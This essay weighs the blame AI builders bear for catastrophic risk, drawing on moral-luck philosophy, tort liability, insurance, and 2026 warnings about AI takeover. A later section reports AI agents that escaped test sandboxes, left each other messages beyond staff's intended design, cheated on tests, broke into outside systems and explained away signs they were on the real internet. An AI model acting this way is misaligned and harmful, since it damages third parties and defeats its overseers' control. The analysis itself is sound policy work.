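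Some critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. Coxon had little to gain from exaggerating, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had shares in OpenAI. He also claimed executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If the warnings were insincere, the builders would be less reckless than they sound, but they would have frightened the public to make money.

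Many other builders had already asked for a slower pace. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards AI that builds improved versions of itself was risky, and he favoured both voluntary restraint and binding rules. The same week, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

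The resignation alarmed politicians. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House member who wanted Congress to act urgently. New York City's council speaker asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on AI safeguards (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Later in September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His two reasons, which did not include Coxon's resignation, were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer and that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models then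 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

The 10 percent at the two laboratories was the risk of one decision, whereas Hubinger's figure covers everything the industry does in ten years. If that risk were spread equally over 10 major releases, each would carry a risk of about 1 percent, and if it were spread over 100, each would carry about 0.1 percent. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, the former OpenAI safety researcher William Saunders suggests that a one in a thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high for the Trinity test. By that standard, even a hundredth of Hubinger's risk could be too much for one company to take.

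### Christiano's part in training AI from human feedback

Paul Christiano's career shows how hard it can be to date a decision and the knowledge behind it. At OpenAI he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Training then adjusts the first model until it produces answers the second rates highly. OpenAI used RLHF to turn a model that continued text into ChatGPT, which answered questions and followed instructions.

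In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they rated highly. Since 2015, he had expected that simple versions of this would run into problems and might not work at all, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a system that behaved well during training might later act against them too quickly for anyone to correct it. He still considered the research worthwhile, and argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits because other techniques worked nearly as well.

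One reader of the post disagreed strongly. They attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Another commenter doubted that Christiano's work had made such a difference, because they thought the team that built ChatGPT would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him.

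By November 2026 Christiano was much more alarmed. He opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and no person could stop them, any more than one of us could stop the US military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports one of his worries, that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, which is a version of the weakness he had expected in his own method.

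Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover within the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slowed down, and thought that no single approach to controlling it had better than even odds of working. He said the companies should stop working on better algorithms "right now", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

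This need not be read as a confession that he should never have worked on RLHF, because his opinion of how dangerous AI could be has changed less than his opinion of how soon the danger will arrive. In 2023, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent. We cannot compare these figures directly with 10 percent in a single year, but he was already very worried in 2023, and by 2026 he thought the worst might be only months away.

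What he learned in 2026 cannot make his choice in 2017 worse. To find fault with that choice, we would have to show that he ignored something he could have known at the time. He could have foreseen that a method for making AI more helpful would also make it easier to sell. He could hardly have foreseen how popular ChatGPT would be, so the reader's $10 billion figure, even if correct, mostly measures a result. If somebody else would have invented RLHF within a year or two, he also contributed little to that result.

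The new information does matter to what he does next. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his statement at the time that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He knew far more when he joined than he did in 2017, so he has much less excuse if he fails to use whatever influence the position gives him.

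### What determines the builders' fault

How much builders are at fault depends on what they believe about the risk, how good their evidence is, what else they could do, what precautions they take, whether the people at risk have a say, and how ready they are to stop. We have to ask these questions about each person separately. An engineer who has never thought about extinction does not share Hubinger's belief just because they both work at Anthropic. If Marks is right that senior employees worry most, then the strongest reason to stop falls on the people with the most power to do so.

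Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence builders might have about whether a system is safe. A mathematical proof would be best, followed by a theory good enough to give precise estimates, as physicists had for nuclear reactions. He doubts that AI will ever have either. Failed attempts to make a system behave dangerously rank lower. The evidence is weaker still if a system does something dangerous and its developers suppress that behaviour without understanding it, since they cannot tell how many similar problems remain. The weakest evidence is what Saunders calls "vibes", a general feeling that the system is probably fine.

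Most of the builders' evidence comes from tests, and it may be getting weaker. Coxon said models often detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Estimates of the overall risk are mainly expert opinion. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. A builder with such poor evidence ought to allow for being badly wrong. Saunders thinks benefits only slightly greater than the harms could never justify a risk to others, although benefits ten times greater than the harms might.

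A person's alternatives depend on their job. A chief executive can delay a training run, and an engineer can refuse to work on it, move to safety research or leave. Carlsmith argues that someone can be right to do safety work even at a company that does more harm than good. I think he is correct, provided that the work makes the company's systems safer and does not mainly make the company look respectable. One employee of a laboratory can therefore be much more at fault than another, even if both have read the same warnings.

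Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls this a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic has also let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. It would deserve credit for these steps even if its next model caused a disaster, but they may not be enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

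Nobody has asked the world's population to accept the risk. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and Carlsmith thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person. Publishing a warning is better than secrecy because it lets people object and governments act, but people do not consent to a danger merely by hearing about it. Saunders asks builders to seek the broadest legitimate authority they can for risky decisions, and at least to involve people with no money or power at stake.

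He also asks anyone in a race to write down in advance what would make them stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That is a serious promise, but outsiders cannot see what the company's leaders believe, and those leaders have strong reasons to keep believing they can succeed. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Saunders proposes a way of stopping that a company might survive, in which it keeps selling its existing models and makes them more reliable but not more capable.

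### Whether it helps that others would build it anyway

Carlsmith does not think that cures and economic growth justify the present risk of building superintelligence, because they would still be available if everyone waited a few years and learned how to build it safely. He thinks the only acceptable reason to build it now is that somebody else may do so anyway. Amodei defends Anthropic along similar lines, but with more optimism. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and rejects the comparison to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, a successful and careful company can show that safety is affordable, attract the best staff and push its rivals to copy it, which he calls a race to the top.

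The critics answer that another company in the race makes everyone hurry. An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a less careful rival would otherwise build transformative AI first, with a 20 percent chance of disaster, and a careful company joins the race with an equal chance of finishing first. If the careful company's system carries a 10 percent risk and the rival's risk stays the same, the overall risk falls to 15 percent. If the rival copies some of the careful company's precautions and cuts its own risk to 14 percent, the overall risk falls to 12 percent. But if competition makes both companies rush, raising the careful company's risk to 15 percent and the rival's to 30 percent, the overall risk rises to 22.5 percent.

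In the last case, the careful company's founders could still truthfully say that it is half as dangerous as its rival, yet the world would be safer if they had never started it. So besides showing that they are more responsible than their competitors, they need evidence about how those competitors respond to them. Amodei reports that rivals become much more interested in a safety practice when job candidates mention it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. That is some evidence, but it comes from the person with the most reason to notice it, and it doesn't show how much faster those rivals now work.

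Carlsmith feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm. He adds that this thought experiment has to account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Many might be making other companies' systems safer or persuading governments to restrain those companies.

Even if a careful company reduces the total risk, it imposes its own share on people who never agreed to it. Carlsmith accepts this. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to build superintelligence with present knowledge. But he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, since some of its competitors say they would carry on. One reader replied that his essay seemed a full justification for not taking the job.

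I don't think his position is inconsistent. A government can support a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons without giving up its own weapons first, but it would be acting in bad faith if it then tried to prevent the treaty. Builders who rely on this defence therefore have to support binding limits on everybody, including limits that would end their lead. Amodei has proposed laws that would require audits and set speed limits on AI development, but he says a complete pause is neither possible nor desirable. Lifland would rather pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if those negotiations fail.

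### Why the builders could not plead ignorance

Builders who cause a disaster often could truthfully say they did not know about a particular flaw in their system. At the unlucky laboratory, no available test could have found it. If the builders also had no reason to expect a flaw of that kind, their ignorance would be a good excuse, as it is for the nurse whose drug came in a mislabelled bottle.

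People who have estimated a 10 percent chance of catastrophe already know that there may be a flaw they cannot find, because their estimate includes that possibility. They cannot later cite the flaw as a surprise, any more than a man who fires a pistol with one loaded chamber in ten can excuse himself by saying he did not know which chamber was next. After a disaster, they could defend themselves only by arguing that the risk was worth taking, or that refusing to take it would have made things worse.

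Someone who believes the danger is large and tells nobody is at least as reckless as someone who admits it, and also deprives other people of the chance to protect themselves. The admission only makes the recklessness easier to prove. Builders who never estimated the risk could not safely plead ignorance after 2026 either, because their colleagues' warnings were in the newspapers and anyone building such systems had a duty to look into them.

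### If superintelligence is impossible

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport thinks the builders are frightened of something they cannot make. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that it would take many more inventions than making language models larger. He regards the idea that AI will make these inventions itself as old science fiction. His confidence is hard to reconcile with recent progress. One of his readers pointed out that the leading models scored below 2 percent on a difficult reasoning test early in 2026 and had solved it by September.

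Suppose he is right anyway. Builders who thought they were risking everyone's lives would then resemble someone who points an empty gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, believing the gun is loaded. The shooter deserves no credit for the stranger's safety. Enoch and Marmor would blame the shooter as much as if the gun had gone off, and Hartman would blame the shooter somewhat less, but still a great deal. So the builders would still be at fault even if the danger was imaginary.

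Unlike the shooter, the builders do not want to hurt anyone. They are more like someone who thinks that one chamber in ten is loaded and fires in the hope of saving a crowd from an attacker. If we judge them by the catastrophe they thought they might cause, it is only fair to consider the good they believed they were doing, such as helping to find cures.

We might judge the builders less harshly if their beliefs about both the risks and the benefits were reasonable. If those beliefs were unreasonable, as Newport thinks, the builders deserve a harsher judgment. Someone who fires a gun at a stranger, foolishly believing it is loaded, still shows how little he cares about the stranger. But a foolish belief that firing will save a crowd is a poor excuse, since people ought to have good grounds before they endanger others. The builders would therefore deserve full blame for the risk they imagined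 but only partial credit for the benefits.

The risk of igniting the atmosphere was imaginary in the same sense, because the air could not burn. The physicists are not to blame for taking that risk, since they did their best to check whether it was real before they tested the bomb. AI builders who suspect that Newport may be right could try to check too. Until they have good evidence that he is, his opinion does not excuse them.

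Newport does not excuse the builders either. He thinks that people who believe they are deciding humanity's fate care less about smaller harms along the way, and he blames that attitude for the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. He considers the builders negligent in ordinary ways, and we can judge those tests without settling whether superintelligence is possible.

Some builders may agree with Newport that there is no danger of extinction and go ahead for that reason. If he is wrong, they will be like someone who fires a loaded gun believing it is empty. Whether their mistake is innocent depends on how carefully they examined the risk, and a quick look would not be enough when so many of their colleagues say the danger is real.

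### The builders and the wartime physicists

In 1942 the physicists had a more urgent reason to hurry than AI builders have now. They feared a German bomb, and nobody could negotiate with Hitler about slowing down. AI companies compete mainly with each other and with Chinese developers. Unlike the German bomb, these rivals are real and close behind. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But many of those rivals say they too would prefer a slower race. Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China among people looking for a reason to press ahead.

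The physicists also had more authority. An elected president had approved the Manhattan Project, although Saunders notes that its leaders hid it from most of Congress. AI builders gave themselves the task, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public. But AI builders work more openly than wartime secrecy allowed. Coxon could explain his resignation to millions of people, whereas Rotblat had to pretend that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife. Governments that hear such warnings and do nothing will share responsibility for a disaster, but that would not reduce the blame the builders deserve.

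The physicists knew that the bomb would kill a great many people if anyone used it, because that was its purpose. They could also calculate, with fairly good theory, that it would not kill everybody. AI builders hope that their systems will kill nobody, but they have no comparable theory for calculating how likely those systems are to kill everyone. Bethe had an argument that other physicists could check when he found atmospheric ignition "incredibly unlikely". Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is a personal judgment, as is any lower figure that another builder might prefer.

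## Rewards and penalties when the worst result leaves no judge

Even if the builders at both laboratories are equally at fault, a society might have good reasons to penalise only the unlucky ones. Courts often do this. But it works only if the builders can pay for the harm they cause and somebody survives to judge them, and an AI catastrophe could rule out both.

### Why courts punish by results

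Results are usually easier to prove than intentions. A court can establish that a pedestrian is dead, but it can only infer how much the driver cared about pedestrians. Victims also need compensation, and the main purpose of tort law is to let injured people sue for it. A careless driver who hits nothing has no victim to compensate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that American tort law treats a negligent person who harms somebody differently from one who harms nobody.

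Judging by results also leaves people free to take small risks. Somebody clearing leaves from a roof might drop a tool on a passer-by. If officials had to approve such risks in advance, they would have to supervise nearly everything people do. Letting people decide for themselves and making them pay if they hurt someone is simpler, and it gives them a reason to be careful. But this works only if they could pay for the harm.

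These reasons explain compensation better than punishment. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why a criminal should get a lighter sentence because the harm he intended happened not to occur, when he may be just as dangerous and wicked. Lamond's *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck* examines the legal theorist Andrew Simester's case for equal sentences. Like Zimmerman, Simester thinks a successful killer is to blame for more than someone who tries to kill and fails, but is not more to blame. He would convict one of murder and the other of attempted murder but give them the same punishment, because he thinks the amount of blame is fixed when the killer fires. He does not rely on the control principle, however, because he thinks a killer has enough control over the death to be guilty of it, even though the gun might have jammed.

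Simester thinks praise works the same way. In his example, Diane gives a charity a painting she believes is worth $5,000, and it turns out to be worth far more. She can take credit for the extra good it does, but she is no more praiseworthy. By this standard, the lucky builders would deserve no extra praise if their system cured more diseases than they had any reason to expect. Lamond is less sure that praise should always ignore success. If Jane sends Keith roses to cheer him up and they do, there seems to be more to praise than her attempt.

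Lamond also points out that people who think two offenders are equally to blame can still defend giving them different sentences on other grounds. Courts already give longer sentences to offenders who hide evidence and shorter ones to those who show remorse.

### A lottery of punishment

The philosopher David Lewis looks for grounds to punish successful attempts more than failed ones in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice. Dee kills his enemy and faces execution, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. Lewis rejects the usual explanations for this difference. Extra punishment for success cannot deter success separately from the attempt, because people who attempt murder don't separately choose whether to succeed. Success is also poor evidence that a criminal tried hard. Even if older criminals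 tended to try harder than younger ones, it would be unjust to sentence people by age.

Lewis then suggests that courts already punish all attempts alike, by lottery. He imagines a court that sentences everyone who attempts murder to the same risk of death that they imposed. A man who gave his victim an 80 percent chance of dying draws from a bundle of eight short straws and two long ones, and dies if he draws a short one. Instead of using straws, officials could re-enact the crime and execute him if the stand-in victim died. The easiest method is to use the original crime as the re-enactment. The criminal is then executed if the victim died and gets a short prison sentence if the victim lived, which is roughly what happens to Dee and Dum.

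This arrangement spares the court the very hard task of working out how large the risk was, or even whether "risk" means the objective chance of death, what a well-informed observer would have believed, or what the criminal believed. Lewis concludes that the lottery is probably unjust, though he cannot explain why. Everyone in it faces the same odds, and people generally accept lotteries as a fair way to hand out burdens that cannot be divided. But if Dee and Dum are equally guilty, they seem to deserve to suffer equally, and one suffers more than the other.

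An answer on AskPhilosophers argues that punishing murder more harshly than attempted murder deters better than punishing both equally. Suppose 30 percent of attempts succeed and every attempt carries six years in prison. If courts gave 13 years for success and 3 for failure instead, the average sentence would still be six years (0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 3). But people planning a murder expect to succeed, so they would focus more on the 13 years. This may be true of murderers, but AI builders hope to avoid the result that would bring the heavy penalty, so it is the result they are most tempted to ignore.

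Lewis's lottery requires somebody to punish the losers. If the unlucky laboratory's system killed everyone, there would be no court and no builders to put on trial. Only the lucky builders could ever come before a judge, and a law that punished only actual harm would let them go. Without this problem, the lottery might seem well suited to AI, because nobody can measure the builders' risk precisely.

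### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Financial penalties fail well before extinction. If p is the chance of a disaster, H is the harm it would do and A is the company's assets, then:

expected payment = p × min(H, A)

The formula uses min(H, A), the smaller of H and A, because a company cannot pay more than it has. The table assumes a 1 percent chance of disaster and a company with $1 trillion in assets.

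| Harm if disaster occurs | Expected harm | Expected payment | Share the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $20 trillion | $200 billion | $10 billion | 5% |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |

In the $20 trillion case, suppose a precaution costing $20 billion would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $100 billion of expected harm but save the company only $5 billion in expected payments, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. A precaution that halved the size of the disaster, from $20 trillion to $10 trillion, would save the company nothing. The law professor Gabriel Weil writes in Noema that once a company faces bankruptcy, further increases in harm are irrelevant to its financial interests.

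Assets of $1 trillion are a generous assumption. Nolan reports that Anthropic was seeking a stock market valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI one of more than $1 trillion. But these valuations mostly reflect expected future profits, many of which would disappear on the day of a disaster, just when victims needed the money.

### When nobody is left to blame

Builders may care more about their reputations than about money. Suppose they would receive praise R if their system worked and blame B from the survivors if it caused a disaster. If the probability of disaster is p, their expected reputation is (1 − p) × R − p × B. With a 10 percent risk, R at 100 and B at 1,000, this comes to 90 − 100 = −10, so builders who cared only about reputation would stop. If a disaster would leave no survivors, nobody could blame them, and their expected reputation would be (1 − p) × R, or 90,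 so the same builders would go ahead even though the possible harm is greater.

The harm does not appear in the second formula, so expected praise stays the same however many people or future generations the builders put at risk. A higher chance of disaster reduces expected praise only slightly, from 0.99R to 0.9R if p rises from 1 to 10 percent. The praise would also be a poor measure of the builders' judgment, since survival is weak evidence that a risk was small.

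Builders who caused human extinction would die too, like the taxi driver who jumps the bridge with passengers in the car. The risk to their own lives does restrain them, but no more than it would if nobody else were at risk. Someone who would accept a 1 percent chance of death to climb a famous mountain might accept the same chance to build a famous AI. This restraint is weaker for builders who think a rival will build the AI anyway, because stopping would not save them.

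Conscience can restrain people more strongly when the possible harm is greater, and it doesn't depend on survivors because it works before the decision. But some people have less of it than others, and competition can make it less effective. If a scrupulous founder declines a risk, a less scrupulous one may take it. If worried engineers resign, as Jacob Coxon did, the people who remain make the decisions.

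Investors are a weaker restraint. Nolan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI will have to describe their risks before selling shares to the public, perhaps including the risk of extinction. But shareholders can lose only what they invested, so extinction would cost them no more money than an ordinary bankruptcy.

### Making smaller accidents expensive

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes a way to collect some of the missing payment while people are still alive to receive it. He identifies two gaps in American law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. He would make AI companies strictly liable, so that they paid for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. Strict liability already applies to people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite.

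In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages that would make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a company's system caused a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, a court would charge the company for that risk as well as for the damage done.

As a simplified example, suppose a practice has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $20 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $20 billion, but a company with $1 trillion has an expected payment of only $1 billion, which leaves $19 billion unpaid. If the practice also has a 20 percent chance of causing a small accident that reveals the danger, courts could recover the difference on average by awarding $19 billion / 0.20 = $95 billion after each such accident. If the chance of disaster were 1 percent, the award would have to be $950 billion,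 nearly everything the company has. If the risk were greater or revealing accidents were rarer, the company could not pay enough, so the proposal works best for risks that are already fairly small.

It also requires courts to estimate the risk, which Lewis's lottery let them avoid. They would do this just after an accident, when people tend to overestimate how likely the harm was.

Weil concedes, in the discussion of his post on LessWrong, that companies might respond by preventing the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. He answers that punitive damages should be large if preventing the small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely, and small otherwise. An agent that broke out of a test environment would then cost its maker far more than a chatbot that libelled somebody, even if both did equal damage. This is the right principle, but applying it requires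 knowing how AI catastrophes would happen, and nobody has yet observed one.

Other critics accept that liability is useful but would give it a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central policy problem. His argument is strong where accidents give warning of worse ones. But if the first serious accident could be the last, there may be no smaller one for anybody to sue over, and only rules that apply beforehand could help.

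Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a section of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, that stops developers and users of AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This makes it harder for a company to blame its software, but it does not make the company pay for a catastrophe that might have happened but didn't.

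### Paying before anything goes wrong

Weil would also make insurance compulsory. In a talk at Harvard in February 2026, he proposed requiring more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). An insurer has to judge the risk in advance and collects its premium whether or not anything goes wrong. The builders at both laboratories would therefore pay the same premium, and they could reduce it by convincing the insurer that they had become safer.

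But insurers can go bankrupt too. If a law required $500 billion of cover, a company with $1 trillion and its insurer could together pay $1.5 trillion. At a 1 percent risk of a $20 trillion disaster, their expected payment would be $15 billion, or 7.5 percent of the expected harm. Nobody would claim on a policy against human extinction, so competing insurers would have no commercial reason to charge for that risk.

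The remaining option is to penalise people for taking the risk, as the law already does with drunk drivers who get home safely. The European Union's AI Act does this by requiring AI developers to reduce certain risks, and companies that fail to do so can be fined up to 3 percent of their yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company with sales of $50 billion could therefore pay up to $1.5 billion even if the risks it took caused no harm. That is less than 1 percent of the expected harm in the $20 trillion example, so for the largest risks regulators would also need the power to stop the work.

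Rules of this kind lose some advantages of judging by results. Regulators have to decide which risks are too large, and they will sometimes forbid things that would have turned out well. That would be intolerable for people clearing leaves from their roofs, but it is easier to accept for a few companies whose mistakes could kill everyone. Regulators can also avoid putting a number on the whole risk by checking specific precautions, such as whether a company has confirmed that its test environments are isolated.

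### The agents that left their test environments

In 2026, isolation failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents escaped the isolated test environments and got into parts of the company's own research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI had intended many of them to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages, which they used to share discoveries and divide up the work. Some agents refused to take part.

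In late May, an internal team had noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. OpenAI also had monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

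OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI paused some training, put its largest planned run of one type on hold and strengthened its monitoring. After one of the most serious alarms, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is false before the company expects them to pause the activity. But OpenAI still began training a more powerful model at the end of August.

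Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which the company's models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It also paused some training and security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

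Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) revised both judgments. It found that its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers re-ran the newest model from various points in the incident, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been "a lucky outcome".

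The re-runs resemble the two-laboratories example because the same model faced the same situation and chance affected whether it stopped. If Anthropic had not repeated the episode, it might still take one lucky run as a sign that its newer models were safer.

### How the authorities responded

Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, questioned Anthropic about how long the incidents had gone unnoticed. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had noticed unusual activity before the review began. The answer would greatly affect how much Anthropic and its partner were at fault.

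In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). By then a legal nonprofit had sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer crime law. The nonprofit claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The nonprofit accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" causing the break-in, so the case may depend on what the company's staff understood as well as on what its agents did.

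California sued OpenAI in November. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's objection that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI". This would be an objection about moral luck if OpenAI and Anthropic had been equally careless and OpenAI's agents had merely done more damage. But the companies made different mistakes, and it is far from obvious which was more at fault. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier with previously unknown methods, after staff had seen warning signs. Anthropic and its partner left a connection open and did not notice for months.

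The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Such a failure would be a better basis for a penalty than the damage alone, because it concerns what the companies did before anything went wrong. An exemption for research makes sense when only the researchers are at risk, but these tests harmed outsiders.

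### Luck, fault or both

OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot", but how close it came to a catastrophe is uncertain. The agents did damage, but they were looking for test answers, not trying to take control of anything. Anthropic also stresses that its models never pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. A court using Weil's formula would have to decide how much more likely a catastrophe was than these facts suggest, and honest experts would give very different answers.

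The incidents are clearer evidence of fault. OpenAI had seen agents getting around its restrictions and ran further tests without its usual monitoring. Anthropic could have checked whether its test environments were connected to the internet. These would have been failings even if no agent had gone where it shouldn't. OpenAI's failure to act on the signs it saw in May is harder to judge, because the company says their importance is clearer in hindsight.

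The harm was small largely because of luck, since the precautions that could have limited it were missing. The penalty should therefore depend mainly on the carelessness and the risk it created, although victims should still receive compensation for their losses. For the same reason, regulators should also inspect a third company that had no incident but never checked its test environments. It was just as careless, even if its agents never tried to get out of them.

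Punishing near misses could also discourage companies from looking for them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both cases the company that caused the harm held the main evidence, and that some of Anthropic's victims learned of it only because Anthropic told them. If a company expected a $100 million penalty after reporting an incident, and a 10 percent chance that outsiders would discover an unreported one, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $1 billion to make reporting cheaper. Regulators could also require every company to keep its test records and let outsiders search them, so that penalties don't fall only on the companies that look hardest for their own mistakes.

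## Choosing before the result is known

Courts and historians can wait for the result before they judge AI builders, but the builders have to choose without it. Someone deciding today whether to train a more powerful model may know that people will praise the decision if it works and condemn it if it fails, but this is little help because nobody can say which will happen. Builders can only do what the evidence supports, and sometimes this means choosing an option they know will not turn out to be the best.

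### A safe drug and two gambles

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson gave an example of such a choice, which Mason (2013) quotes in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. A doctor called Jill is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

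Jill should obviously prescribe drug A, even though she knows it is not the best drug for John, because one of B and C would cure him. To try for the best drug, she would have to guess between B and C, with an even chance of killing John, who only has a rash.

Objectivists hold that the right action is the one that would actually have the best consequences. Prospectivists hold that it is the one it would be rational to choose, given the person's unavoidable ignorance. Mason defends prospectivism but admits that Jackson's example will not convert a determined objectivist. Fred Feldman says that in a case like Jill's, the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would really work best.

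The two sides may partly be talking about different things. Suppose researchers later discover that a patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure. Jill might then say that the right thing would have been to prescribe B, because she wants to do better with her next patient. John might say that she did the right thing in prescribing A, because he wants his doctors to be sensible. Both remarks are natural. Founders of a successful AI company who say they were right could likewise mean that their choice turned out to be the best one or that it was sensible given what they knew, but their success supports only the first claim.

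On Mason's version of prospectivism, the right choice depends on the beliefs, probabilities and values that a reasonable person, who need not be a genius, would have in the same position. A founder who has talked himself into thinking that a system is safe therefore cannot defend releasing it by saying that it looked safe to him.

Jill at least knows the odds. Mason describes a harder case, invented by the philosopher Holly Smith, in which a doctor called Harry chooses between three treatments. All of them might work, but at worst the first would leave the patient without the use of a foot, the second without the use of the left hand, and the third without the use of the right hand, which would be worst of all. Harry has no idea how likely any of these outcomes is. A colleague who does know tells him only that the treatment endangering the foot is not the best choice on the evidence. Harry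 might still sensibly choose it, since he cannot tell which of the other two is better. Mason replies that the colleague's knowledge does not change what is best given Harry's own beliefs. AI builders often resemble Harry more than Jill, because they can describe the worst outcome much more confidently than they can say how likely it is.

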